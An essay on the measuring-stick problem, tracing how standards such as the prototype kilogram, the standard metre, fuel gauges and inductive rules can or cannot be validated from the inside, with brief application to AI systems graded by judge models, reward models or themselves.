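# Whether an evaluation standard can be checked by the system it evaluates: the measuring-stick problem

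## What it takes to check a standard

The measuring-stick problem is the difficulty of showing that a standard is right when every available check depends on that standard. A standard is anything people use to judge something else, such as a measuring rod, an exam, a rule of inference, or a computer program that grades other programs. Philosophers have argued about the problem since antiquity, and metrologists, the scientists who maintain units of measurement, have run into it in the laboratory. It now also matters in artificial intelligence, where systems often grade the work of other AI systems and sometimes their own. The term also refers to a narrower question in the theory of agents, which is what resource, such as money or energy, could serve as a measuring stick for utility (the value a system places on outcomes).

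### The prototype kilogram

From 1889 until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one object, the international prototype of the kilogram, so the prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition. It is a platinum-iridium cylinder about 39 mm high and 39 mm wide. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, after its French name) kept it at Sèvres, near Paris, with six official copies in a vault that took three keys to open. The BIPM calibrated other countries' copies by weighing them against its own cylinders.

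In *The SI unit of mass*, Davis (2003) of the BIPM reviewed a century of weighings and found that most of the official copies of the international prototype kilogram had gained about 0.05 mg relative to it, or 5 parts in 100 million. In the round of comparisons that began in 1988, 22 of 27 other cylinders had also gained mass relative to the prototype.

The weighings don't show that the copy "gained" mass, though, because a balance measures only the difference between the copy's mass and the prototype's. When that difference grows by 0.05 mg, the copy may have become heavier, the prototype may have become lighter, or both may have become heavier, the copy by more. Weighing more copies doesn't remove the ambiguity. If every mass in the safe changed by the same amount, the differences between them would stay the same, so no weighing inside the safe could detect the change. To get masses from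 the differences, metrologists have to assign a value to one of the masses, and they assign the prototype one kilogram at every date. Any change in the difference between a copy and the prototype is then attributed to the copy.

If dozens of copies shifted the same way relative to the prototype, the prototype may be what changed, as a BIPM study suggested as early as 1939. But this inference assumes that the copies would have changed independently of one another. They were made of the same alloy, came mostly from one supplier, and were washed the same way with solvent and steam. Davis knew of no plausible mechanism for a steady gain by the copies or for a loss by the prototype, and wrote that "one is left in doubt". The entire set might even have been drifting together relative to the constants of physics.

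In 2014 the BIPM washed and weighed the prototype again. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that the official copies had moved by an average of only 1 microgram (µg, a thousandth of a milligram) relative to it since the previous round, so the old trend had not continued. For two decades the BIPM had calibrated other people's kilograms with a set of working cylinders, which it kept in line by comparing them with one another. In 2013 it put the uncertainty of the result at 7 µg, but comparison with the prototype showed an error of 35 µg, five times as large. The BIPM had missed this error even though its balances were precise (repeated weighings during the campaign scattered by just 0.4 µg) and the cylinders agreed well with one another.

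The definition of the kilogram changed on 20 May 2019. It now assigns an exact number to the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, and laboratories use that number to determine the kilogram. Some use a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that depends on the constant. Others add up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. The results do not yet agree well enough for each laboratory to set the kilogram independently. According to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025), ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, and everyone uses a consensus value from 1 March 2026. This value lowers masses on the old prototype's scale by 12 µg and has a standard uncertainty of 20 µg.

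Before 2019, the claim that the prototype was 12 µg short of a kilogram would have been a contradiction. It is now a measurement, though the 12 µg difference is within the uncertainty. Using an outside reference has also made calibrations less certain. The BIPM gives a typical uncertainty of 21 µg for its own calibrations against the consensus value, compared with 5 µg against the old prototype.

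### Defining and tracking

Philosophers have debated this puzzle using the standard metre, a bar kept in Paris. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* that we can say neither that the bar is one metre long nor that it isn't, and he attributed this to its special role in measuring. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, thought this must be wrong, and asked why a bar 39.37 inches long isn't a metre long. On his account, the bar is used to pick out a certain length, and "one metre" names that length even in situations where heat would have stretched the bar. The bar therefore might not have been a metre long, although whoever used it to fix the unit knows that it is without measuring it. Salmon (1988), in *How to Measure the Standard Metre*, mostly sides with Kripke but holds that the person must at least look at the bar to know this. Salmon finds no clear sense in the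 idea of measuring the bar by means of itself.

Müller (2023), in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre*, objects that the debate has little to do with metrology, and doubts that Wittgenstein even endorsed the famous remark. If "one metre" meant "as long as that bar", then bending the bar so that it came out 0.1% shorter would have increased the distance from London to New York. No metrologist would have accepted that. Metrologists had made copies so that they could compare them, and the comparisons showed that the official metre of 1889 had shrunk by half a micrometre.

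Müller is right about the practice, and the practice brings out a distinction. To say that the bar had shrunk, metrologists had to stop treating it as the last word on length and treat it as a stand-in for a stable length that the bar and its copies were all supposed to preserve. Only in that second role could it be off. (The finding also assumed that the copies had not all stretched, which is the kilogram's difficulty over again.)

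Some standards define a unit, and others track a property. A standard that defines its unit can be unsuitable, because it can wear down or drift until science and trade become unworkable, but it cannot be wrong, because there is nothing it is supposed to match. A standard that tracks is supposed to measure a particular property, as a thermometer is supposed to measure temperature and a driving test the ability to drive, so it can be wrong by failing to measure that property correctly.

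The same piece of metal can start as a model of a standard and later become the standard. The prototype's predecessor, a platinum cylinder from the end of the 18th century, was supposed to have the mass of a litre of water at its densest. Later work, which Davis recounts, put the greatest density of water at 999.972 kg per cubic metre, so a litre of water is 28 mg lighter than the kilogram. Metrologists kept the metal as the standard and abandoned the water, so the cylinder, which was inaccurate as a model of the litre, could not be wrong as the definition of the kilogram.

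Anyone can make a test infallible by declaring that "ability" means whatever the test measures. The scores then carry no information about anything else, and people who read exam results nearly always want to know about something else. A standard meant to measure something beyond itself still has to be validated, which means showing that its verdicts track that target.

### The argument in premises

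The general argument that validation cannot be completed from the inside runs as follows.

1. Validating a standard takes a comparison that could have gone against it.
2. A comparison of a thing with itself, at one time and in one respect, cannot go against it.
3. So validation needs a second source of verdicts on the same target.
4. Agreement with the second source supports the standard only if there is reason to think the second source accurate.
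5. That reason comes from a further source, or from the original standard, or from nowhere.
6. So the chain of checks runs on without end, or comes back round to a standard already in it, or stops at something that nobody has checked.

Much of the argument depends on premise 1, which can be stated exactly using probability theory. After a standard passes a test, the odds that it is accurate equal the earlier odds multiplied by the probability that an accurate standard would pass and divided by the probability that an inaccurate one would. If an accurate standard would pass 95 times in 100 and an inaccurate one 19 times in 100, a pass multiplies the odds by five. If the standard was bound to pass whether or not it was accurate, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change.

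Premise 2 is narrower than it looks. A rubber ruler can give two lengths for one table, and an examiner who marks the same essay twice can arrive at two grades. Such self-checks can reveal an error, since two conflicting results cannot both be right. Passing one rules out that inconsistency and little more, because an examiner who always deducts a mark for left-handed writing would make the same mistake both times.

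A stronger objection targets premise 4. Two witnesses can support each other even if nobody vouches for either, provided they have no common reason to tell the same false story. The reply is that someone must then have grounds for thinking the witnesses would not go wrong in the same way. This demand is weaker than requiring grounds for thinking either witness accurate, and sometimes much easier to meet, but it must still be met.

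### The problem of the criterion

In philosophy this argument is the problem of the criterion, a criterion being a standard for telling truth from falsehood. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a Greek sceptic's handbook from the late second century CE, lists five "modes", patterns of argument for bringing an opponent to suspend judgement. Infinite regress, circular reasoning and bare hypothesis are among them, and they match the ends of the chain in step 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* explains why no other ending is possible: a series of grounds either goes on for ever or stops, and if it stops, it stops either at the claim it began with or at something without support. (Philosophers now speak of epistemic circularity when somebody defends a source's reliability with premises from that same source.)

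Sextus Empiricus argues that anyone who assumes a hypothesis as a starting point, without proof, gives everyone else an equal right to assume the opposite. Elsewhere he applies the argument to standards themselves. A criterion of truth either has a judge's approval or lacks it. If it lacks approval, it is unclear why anyone should trust it. If it has approval, the same question applies to whatever approved it.

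Scholars dispute how much this proves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Barnes reads the modes as showing that regress, circularity and hypothesis are bad forms of argument, while Benjamin Morison suggests that they are ways to produce an equally strong opposing argument. On either reading, the conclusion is suspension of judgement. The argument does not settle whether any given standard is accurate, so a standard that nobody can vouch for may still be excellent.

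The modern form of the problem comes from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) sets out two questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide whether we know? Answering either would let us answer the other, but the sceptic says we can't answer either one first, so we can never answer them at all. Chisholm saw two ways to start anyway. A "methodist" begins with a method and uses it to decide which cases count as knowledge, as John Locke and David Hume did when they made derivation from sense experience the test. A "particularist" begins with cases that seem plain, such as G. E. Moore's "this is a hand", and looks for a method that gets them right.

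Chisholm preferred to start from cases because a sweeping rule adopted at the outset is arbitrary, and Hume's rule, applied strictly, would throw out the knowledge that there are trees and houses. But starting from cases is also an assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* objects that a particularist, who starts from cases, can't give a reason for the first ones without ceasing to be a particularist. Chisholm granted that every answer begs the question, including the sceptic's. Others have looked for further options, such as revising cases and methods together until they give the best overall explanation, which is close to how physicists came to trust thermometers.

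No validation can satisfy a sceptic who grants nothing, but most people who check a standard have an easier task. In Chisholm's illustration, someone who sorts good apples from bad by written directions can bite into a few. The taste of an apple does not come from the directions, so it can show that they are wrong. An anchor is a source of this kind, one that can be used to judge the target and whose errors do not come from the standard or system being checked. An anchor may be imprecise, and it must itself be trusted, so the chain of checks still ends in something unproven. But it ends outside the standard or system being checked, which is as much as the kilogram's new definition achieved.

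### How a standard can depend on what it judges

In AI, most evaluation standards are themselves software. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers compare these models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its answer key is the set of answers or tests that determine what counts as correct. When no key could list every acceptable answer, as with essays, another language model, called a judge, often does the grading.

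A reward model also gives scores, but for use in training. Developers usually build one from records of which answers people preferred, so that it can score answers no person has seen. In each round of training, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. In Chisholm's terms, this approach starts out particularist, because the reward model is built from particular human choices and then used as a general method for scoring other answers.

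A standard depends most directly on what it judges when the two are the same thing, as with the prototype kilogram and the unit of mass. In AI, this happens in self-grading, where a system's own verdicts decide its score or training reward. The two are less strictly identical here than with the prototype, since a model may reject an answer it has just produced, much as people catch their own slips. A mistaken belief is harder to catch, because a model that relies on it both when answering and when grading will accept the wrong answer.

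A checker that shares an origin with what it checks is only partly independent of it. When the official copies of the kilogram were weighed against the prototype, discrepancies did appear. But the copies and the prototype shared an alloy, a washing method and storage conditions, so a change from any of those causes could have affected all of them alike. Two language models may likewise have learned from much the same text, or one from the other's output. When one judges the other, a pass is some evidence of quality, but weaker evidence than a pass from an unrelated judge, because the two may have shared errors. These are mistakes that two judges make together more often than chance would produce.

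Training can also tie a system to its standard. Davis describes how the makers of the first forty numbered copies adjusted each cylinder until it was within 1 mg of the prototype. When the cylinders afterwards weighed within 1 mg of the prototype, that was evidence of good workmanship, but not that the prototype or any of the cylinders had the mass of a litre of water. Similarly, a language model that has gone through many rounds of training by reward has been adjusted to score well with its reward model. Its high scores show that the training worked, but checking whether its answers are good requires something that took no part in the training.

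A judge can be tied to the system it evaluates in several ways at once. A developer might use a copy of a language model as the judge and train the original on the copy's scores. The judge and the original would then have started as the same system and learned from the same text, and the original would also have been trained to obtain the judge's scores.

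## A source that vouches for itself

The American philosopher William Alston gave the term "epistemic circularity" its present meaning in 1986, when he asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The natural way is to check its track record. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) sets out this argument step by step, and a shortened version follows.

1. On many past occasions our senses indicated various things, such as that a cup was on the table or that it was raining.
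2. Those things were true.
3. So our senses were accurate on those occasions.
4. So our senses are generally reliable.

Step 3 follows from the two before it, and step 4 generalises from a large sample, as people do when they conclude that all ravens are black. Neither premise states that the senses are reliable, so the argument does not explicitly assume its conclusion. But if somebody asks how we know that the cup was on the table, we answer that we saw it there, or looked again, or picked it up. Alston pointed out that a critic who kept pressing would eventually make us defend step 2 by appealing to the reliability of the senses, which is the conclusion. We rely on that conclusion in practice whenever we accept the premises, even if we have never put it into words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston thought that the same problem applied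 to memory, introspection and reasoning, since nobody can argue for any of them without using it somewhere.

Perception is a hard case because we have nothing to replace it with. In 2000 another philosopher, Jonathan Vogel, described a smaller one. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works perfectly, but she has no evidence that it does and no other information about the fuel level. One morning the gauge reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right this time. She does the same every day for weeks, whatever the reading, and finally infers from this flawless record that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting yourself off the ground by your own bootstraps.

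Most philosophers agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. A real driver would learn something, as Bondy points out in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, because she would see the needle sink as she drove and rise when she filled up. Titelbaum rules this out in *Tell Me You Love Me* by supposing that her brother drives the car and partly refills it each day, so that the pattern of readings gives her no clue. Cohen applies the same procedure to colour vision in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. Someone looks at a series of cards, judges the colour of each, notes that every judgement matches the card, and concludes that their colour vision is reliable. Cohen finds it absurd that anyone could become justified in this way. The difficulty of stopping such reasoning is called the problem of easy knowledge.

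### What a passed check is worth

How much Roxanne has learned depends on the factor by which a passed check multiplies the odds that a standard is good. That factor is called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(pass if good) / P(pass if bad)

Roxanne's check compares the gauge's reading with a belief she copied from the gauge. The two will match whether or not the gauge works, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a hundred such checks leave the odds that the gauge works unchanged.

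Suppose she now has a dipstick that agrees with a working gauge 95% of the time, the rest being slips in reading one or the other, and with a broken gauge 25% of the time, by luck. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 95/25, or 3.8. Three agreements multiply them by about 55, which takes even odds to a probability of about 98%. A disagreement happens 5% of the time with a working gauge and 75% of the time with a broken one, so it divides the odds by 15, enough to cancel two agreements.

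Roxanne can multiply the ratios only if each dip is an independent test. A gauge stuck at "half" will match the dipstick as long as the tank stays half full, so three dips in one afternoon provide little more evidence than one. To get the full factor of 55, she has to dip the tank at different fuel levels.

The dipstick can serve as an anchor because it responds to the fuel and its mistakes don't come from the gauge. But Roxanne needs some reason to accept figures like 95% and 25%. If she didn't know whether dipsticks get wet in petrol, she couldn't claim that agreement was more likely with a good gauge than with a bad one.

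### Which step to blame

The ratio shows that Roxanne has gained nothing, but each of her steps looks sound, and philosophers disagree about which one to reject. Titelbaum shows that the problem can't lie only in the last step, where she generalises from past readings to all readings. If she knows beforehand that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she needs only one reading. The gauge reads "full", the tank is full, so the gauge was right, so it is always right. The result is just as absurd, even though she hasn't generalised from past readings.

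Cohen blames any theory that allows a source to give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Under such a theory, Roxanne first collects facts about her tank and then uses them to certify the gauge. Requiring her to know the gauge is reliable before she learns anything from it would prevent this. Cohen's own principle requires her to know that the gauge is reliable but leaves open which knowledge comes first, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that only the stricter version, with reliability first, will stop her. But if the stricter version applies to every source, including eyesight, nobody can begin to learn anything, and we are back with the problem of the criterion.

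It also fails to catch every case of bootstrapping. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, adapts an example from Jonathan Weisberg in which a man called Charles owns a barometer he knows is reliable. He doesn't know whether it is right 95% of the time or always, and he thinks the two equally likely. Each day he reads the barometer and becomes certain that the pressure is what it shows. After a hundred days he has, by his own account, a hundred correct readings. A barometer that is right 95% of the time would do that only about six times in a thousand, so he concludes that his is perfect. Charles has done what Roxanne did, although he knew from the start that his source was reliable.

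Weisberg's remedy is to ban feedback. People often draw intermediate conclusions from their evidence and then reason from those to further conclusions. Weisberg would allow this only if the original evidence alone already makes the final conclusion probable enough. Charles's original evidence is a list of a hundred readings, "high" or "low". With no other information about the weather, that list is just as likely to come from the 95% barometer as from the perfect one, so it can't support the conclusion that his barometer is perfect. Using the list to form a hundred beliefs about air pressure adds no support. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp think a blanket ban rules out too much good reasoning, and that milder restrictions would be enough to block Roxanne's inference.

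Titelbaum looks at the investigation as a whole and asks what the investigator could have known before it began. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if the investigator starts without justification for the claim but knows in advance that she will not end up with justification for denying it and that, if it is true, she will end up with justification for believing it. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows such an investigation, apart from a few odd cases, such as those involving memory loss.

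In one example, a king hears from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a great seducer. He orders the jester, on pain of death, to entertain the court with stories of his conquests. The stories must be true if he has any conquests, and invented but convincing if he has none. The jester is in fact a seducer, and he tells true stories all evening. If the king is justified in believing each story, he can conclude from them together that the rumour was right. Yet he knew before the jester spoke that he would hear stories of conquests whether or not there had been any.

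Vogel had already considered the idea that Roxanne's fault lay in following a procedure with only one possible result, but doubted it. Someone who asks herself whether she is conscious can also get only one answer, yet she surely knows that she is. Titelbaum replies that this is not a no-lose investigation, because she was never able to ask the question while lacking justification for the answer. The likelihood test gives the same result. A check that cannot fail leaves the odds unchanged, even if they were already overwhelming, so showing that the check is worthless does not count against the thing checked.

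A theory of justification could rule out no-lose investigations by holding that people can always tell when they lack justification for a belief. Roxanne knows that if the gauge is reliable, she will finish with justification for thinking so. If she finished without it, she would notice and infer that the gauge is unreliable. But her procedure can never give her grounds for that conclusion, so she must be certain to finish with justification. Since she can work this out in advance, she must have had that justification before she began, which contradicts the first condition. A theory could also let people trust certain sources without evidence, as the philosopher Crispin Wright proposes for perception, or deny that someone justified in believing several things is justified in believing what follows from them. Anyone who rejects all of these options and still thinks that knowledge is possible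 seems to have to accept the king's method.

Barnett argues that there is nothing special about using a questionable source to judge its own reliability, because one may not rely on it for any question. Roxanne went wrong on the first morning, when she believed that the tank was full. If she were entitled to that belief, she could conclude that the gauge was right that day, and by the same reasoning that it was right on each of the next nine. A gauge that picked at random among five readings would be right ten days in a row about once in ten million attempts, so anyone entitled to believe in such a record could not sensibly remain unsure whether the gauge was reliable. Since Roxanne plainly should remain unsure, she was not entitled to the beliefs that make up the record.

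She doesn't have to ignore the gauge either. In the simplest cases, Barnett says, her confidence in a reading should equal the source's expected reliability, which is the average of the accuracies it might have, each weighted by its probability. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing between two answers, its expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50%, or 75%. Someone who is 75% confident in each answer gains nothing from bootstrapping, because that figure already accounts for the chance that the source is guessing. Charles should be 97.5% confident in each reading. His mistake was to round this up to certainty a hundred times and then treat the rounded results as evidence of reliability.

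Barnett's diagnosis seems to me too simple in only one respect, which Barnett recognises. A rule that suits fuel gauges may not suit a person's own faculties, because we have to use our faculties to decide whether to trust them.

### The case for circular arguments

Some philosophers defend circular arguments, at least for perception. They usually start from reliabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes as a family of views on which a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process behind it. In the simplest version, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. If our eyes are reliable, we are justified in believing that the cup was on the table, and the track-record argument passes that justification on to its conclusion. Vogel presented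 Roxanne as a refutation of reliabilism. Alston accepted the consequence that a circular argument can justify belief in its conclusion.

But Alston also saw that this argument offers little. It works only if the source really is reliable, and believers in crystal balls can likewise say that if crystal-gazing is reliable, its track record will show that it is. "This is to offer a stone instead of bread", Alston wrote. People ask whether a source is reliable because they want to separate good sources from bad ones, and an argument that can be made equally well for either kind doesn't help them do that.

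Bondy uses this concession against the reliabilists. If unreliable sources can produce circular arguments in their own favour as easily as reliable ones can, then believing the conclusions of such arguments is an unreliable process, and by the reliabilists' own rule those beliefs are unjustified. Hilary Kornblith, another reliabilist, had described an exception in which Roxanne has an unconscious knack for running her procedure only on instruments that work, so her conclusions are usually true. Bondy replies that their reliability comes from the knack. The likelihood test supports this reply, because the fact that she ran the procedure would be evidence that the gauge works, but the result would still add no evidence.

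Michael Bergmann instead distinguishes malignant from benign circularity. The circularity is malignant when someone who seriously doubts their colour vision tries to remove the doubt by looking at coloured cards, since the doubt extends to everything they see on the cards. Someone who has no such doubt may, on Bergmann's view, come to know that a faculty is reliable by using it. The distinction explains why circular arguments never persuade a doubter. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, it doesn't deal with Roxanne, who has no doubts about her gauge but doesn't know whether it works.

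James Van Cleve offers a more general defence of bootstrapping. He argues that theories that forbid it altogether lead to scepticism, so we have to choose between knowledge that comes too easily and no knowledge at all. This is a good reason to let people trust their eyes before testing them, but a poor reason to let them trust their eyes more after a test that was bound to succeed.

### Using a rule of inference on itself

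Philosophers disagree far more about circular arguments for rules of inference. The standard example is induction, the practice of expecting unexamined cases to resemble examined ones. Induction has served people well so far, which seems to be a reason to keep using it. In the 18th century David Hume objected that this argument is itself inductive and so assumes what it is meant to show.

Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, argues that Hume's objection proves less than people suppose. Someone who relied only on past inductions to conclude that induction had worked, without checking whether its predictions came true, would be making Roxanne's mistake, which Lipton calls self-certification. But people who predicted that bread would nourish them and that the sun would rise then observed what happened. Because the results came from observation, the record could have been a bad one. Lipton's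 test for a good inference is whether we would have refrained from drawing it if its conclusion had been false. Roxanne fails this test because she would have certified a broken gauge, but the argument from induction's record may pass it.

Lipton considers the reply that if induction is unreliable, a record of past failures is no evidence about the future, so looking at the record was never a real test. Lipton answers that a bad record would only have to make us stop believing that induction will succeed, not prove that it will fail. Lipton grants that none of this will persuade a sceptic who refuses to reason inductively at all, but thinks an argument that fails against that sceptic can still be worth something to everyone else.

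Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, defends a similar position in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. People who ask whether to trust their own brains have to use their brains to answer, and handing the question to a computer program would still be their own decision. Yudkowsky still thinks every assumption is open to question. People can examine an assumption using all their intelligence, even if that intelligence partly rests on it, and the assumption may fail.

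To show that this doesn't justify every circular argument, Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one saying that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing connected the writing to any atom, so we can't explain how the paper could have come to match the facts about helium. We can plausibly explain how brains came to match the facts, because natural selection would have eliminated creatures that consistently expected the opposite of what experience suggested. This explanation is still circular, since it relies on biology, which people learned by using their brains. Yudkowsky admits this and offers only common sense for telling acceptable circular arguments from bad ones.

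Yudkowsky also imagines minds that reason the opposite way from us, so that the more often something has happened, the less they expect it to happen again. Their predictions keep failing. Asked why they stick to the method, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their rule, a long run of failures is a reason to expect success. Their rule therefore supports its own continued use when applied to its record, just as ours does.

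The evidence alone can't decide between the two starting assumptions, as Yudkowsky's example of an urn shows. Someone draws nine balls, three red and six white. If the urn's maker chose the proportion of red at random, with every proportion equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten red balls and ten white, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the eleven balls left are red. After the same nine draws, someone who made the first assumption should bet on white and someone who made the second should bet on red, and the rules of probability don't determine which assumption is right.

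The likelihood test has this limit too. Induction's long record of success is strong evidence against the hypothesis that induction never works. But the hypothesis that it has worked until today and will fail from tomorrow predicts the same record as the hypothesis that it will keep working, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, as it was for Roxanne. People who dismiss a breakdown tomorrow do so because they already thought it improbable, and Yudkowsky's backward reasoners would disagree with them about that. Lipton is right that induction has passed tests it could have failed. Hume is also right that we can't use those results to draw conclusions about the future without relying on induction itself.

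Whether induction can support itself is more disputed than whether a gauge can, because Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick and doesn't have to reason in a circle. When she does, all her data come from the gauge, whereas the data on induction come largely from observation. Anyone who proposed to check induction with another rule would have to explain why that rule deserved more trust.

### Asking the source directly

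Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, said that using reasoning to prove that reasoning can be trusted is like asking a man of doubtful honesty whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar will both say yes. But a source can be unreliable without being a liar. Barnett works out what difference this makes by imagining an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random.

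A visitor called Carol meets an islander who is equally likely to be either, and asks whether he is a knight. A knight is certain to say yes. A fool says yes half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and a yes raises the probability that he is a knight from 1/2 to 2/3. A no settles the matter, because no knight would give that answer. Carol has checked a source by its own testimony and learned something, since the check could have failed. (She would have learned more by asking about almost anything she could look up.)

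Keith DeRose has defended Descartes, who used reason to argue that reason is trustworthy, on similar grounds. Reason might have undermined itself, so the fact that it didn't gives us some reason to trust it. Barnett objects that Descartes was worried about a demon who had made his reason systematically wrong. Suppose the island also has knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and the stranger is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave. A knave will also say yes when asked whether he is a knight. After a yes, the probabilities are 40% for a knight, 40% for a knave and 20% for a fool. The stranger is now more likely to be a knight, but his expected reliability is still 50%, so Carol has no more reason than before to follow his directions to the harbour.

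Roxanne could test her gauge without a dipstick by repeating a reading, as an examiner might mark the same essay twice. She could leave the car locked overnight and compare the evening reading with the morning one. If they agree, she has some evidence that the gauge doesn't pick its readings at random, since a random gauge would repeat itself only one time in five. She has no evidence against a gauge stuck at "full". She still learns more from this one comparison than from all her weeks of matching the gauge against beliefs she took from it, because those matches would have turned out the same with any gauge.

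## Why a standard's good opinion of itself proves little

Roxanne had to compile the fuel gauge's favorable record herself, because the gauge measures only fuel. A method for drawing conclusions from evidence can produce such a record directly, because people can use it to estimate its own accuracy. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis asked what anyone learns from doing this.

### Magazines that rank magazines

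Lewis used "inductive method" to mean any systematic rule for turning evidence into degrees of belief. Such a rule gives a probability for each possible value of a quantity, and the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities, is an estimate. The quantity might be the speed of a racehorse or the accuracy of an inductive method. But anyone who wants to estimate which method is most accurate needs a method to make the estimate, and the winner may depend on which one they use. Lewis compared them to a shopper in a world where consumer magazines rank consumer magazines as well as cars, so that someone who doesn't yet know which magazine to trust can't find out by reading one.

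Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. This is easy to achieve. Lewis borrows an example from the philosopher S. F. Barker, in which a fortune-teller uses her crystal ball to check whether crystal gazing is reliable and gets the answer yes.

Failing the test matters much more than passing it. Suppose someone trusts a method but, by that method's estimates, another is more accurate. If they want accuracy and really trust the first method, they should switch to the second. If the second method's estimates also favor a rival, they should switch again, and they can stop only when they reach an immodest method, one whose estimates rank no rival above it. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust. It isn't sufficient, because crystal gazing is immodest too, so we have to choose among immodest methods on other grounds.

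### Carnap's rules

How much the requirement helps depends on how many methods meet it. Lewis tried it on a family of rules that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose that things come in k kinds, and that someone has examined s of them and found s_i of kind i. Carnap's rules give the probability that the next thing will be of kind i as

(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ)

This is the share of kind i in a sample padded with λ imaginary things, divided equally among the kinds. The number λ expresses caution in learning from experience. At λ = 0 the probability is simply the observed share. As λ grows, it takes more observations to move the probability away from 1/k, and if λ is infinite nothing will move it. After seven red balls and three white ones, the probability of another red is 70% with λ = 0, 67% with λ = 2 and 57% with λ = 20. (Yudkowsky's first urn, where three reds in nine draws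 made the chance of another red 4/11, is the rule with λ = 2.)

Carnap measured a rule's inaccuracy by the average squared error of its estimates of how common each kind is. On this measure, the best λ depends on how uneven the population is. Let R be the sum of the squares of the true shares, which is 1 if everything is of one kind and 1/k if all the kinds are equally common. The most accurate rule then has

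λ = (1 − R) / (R − 1/k)

If everything is of one kind, the best λ is zero, because a single observation shows which kind it is and caution only makes the estimate worse. If the kinds are equally common, the best λ is infinite, because 1/k is the right answer and using the sample can only move the estimate away from it. Nobody choosing a rule knows R, but they can use any of the rules to estimate R from the sample, and from that which λ is best. A rule is immodest if using it this way gives its own λ as the best one.

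Suppose the seven red balls and three white ones came from a very large population. Using λ = 2, we estimate that the best value of λ is about 4.6. Using 4.6, we estimate that it is about 6.4. Repeating this gives higher and higher values that settle only at 14, where the estimated best value is the same as the value used to estimate it. Lewis proved that exactly one λ is immodest in this way, whatever the sample.

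Lewis rejected this answer to the question of which of Carnap's rules to use, though it looks complete. When the sample is empty, or contains things of only one kind, the immodest rule is λ = 0. Before observing anything, someone who uses this rule is certain that any two things are of the same kind. After seeing one red ball, they are certain that the entire population is red. The rule would never make a mistake in such a population, so it supports its own use, much as crystal gazing does.

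If people should use only immodest rules from Carnap's family, and nobody should use λ = 0, then in these cases they have no acceptable rule. Lewis thought this was worse than ordinary scepticism. Ordinary scepticism holds only that there is no good reason to choose any particular method, but here there would be a good reason to reject each one. Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and preferred to blame Carnap's measure of accuracy.

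Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, blamed a conceptual error in Lewis's equations. Lewis described the proposed correction in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), which was that an estimate of accuracy should ignore how a rule would do in circumstances the evidence has already ruled out. With that change, every λ is immodest on any evidence. Spielman concluded that the test was of no value for choosing between values of λ.

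### Scoring rules that everyone passes

Statisticians and philosophers have since studied measures of accuracy under which self-recommendation is guaranteed. A scoring rule sets a penalty for a stated probability once the outcome is known. The best-known one, the Brier score, is the squared distance from the truth. A forecaster who announces a 0.7 probability of rain pays 0.3², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.7², or 0.49, if it stays dry. If her real confidence in rain is p and she announces q, the penalty she should expect is

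p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she announces the probability she believes. Someone who is 70% confident therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 from announcing 0.7, and 0.25 from announcing either 0.5 or 0.9. Someone who is 20% confident expects 0.16 from announcing 0.2, and 0.41 from announcing 0.7. Each expects a lower penalty than the other person's, and both have calculated correctly from their own beliefs.

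A scoring rule is strictly proper if every forecaster who obeys the laws of probability expects the lowest penalty from announcing her own probabilities. James Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) shows that some plausible rules lack this feature. If the penalty is the distance from the truth, a forecaster who is 70% confident expects a penalty of 0.42 from announcing 0.7 but only 0.30 from announcing 1. This rule gives an absurd result for a fair die. She is 5/6 confident that any given face won't come up, so she would expect to improve her accuracy by becoming certain that none of the six will. If the penalty is the cube of the distance, the forecaster who is 70% confident expects the lowest penalty from announcing about 0.6.

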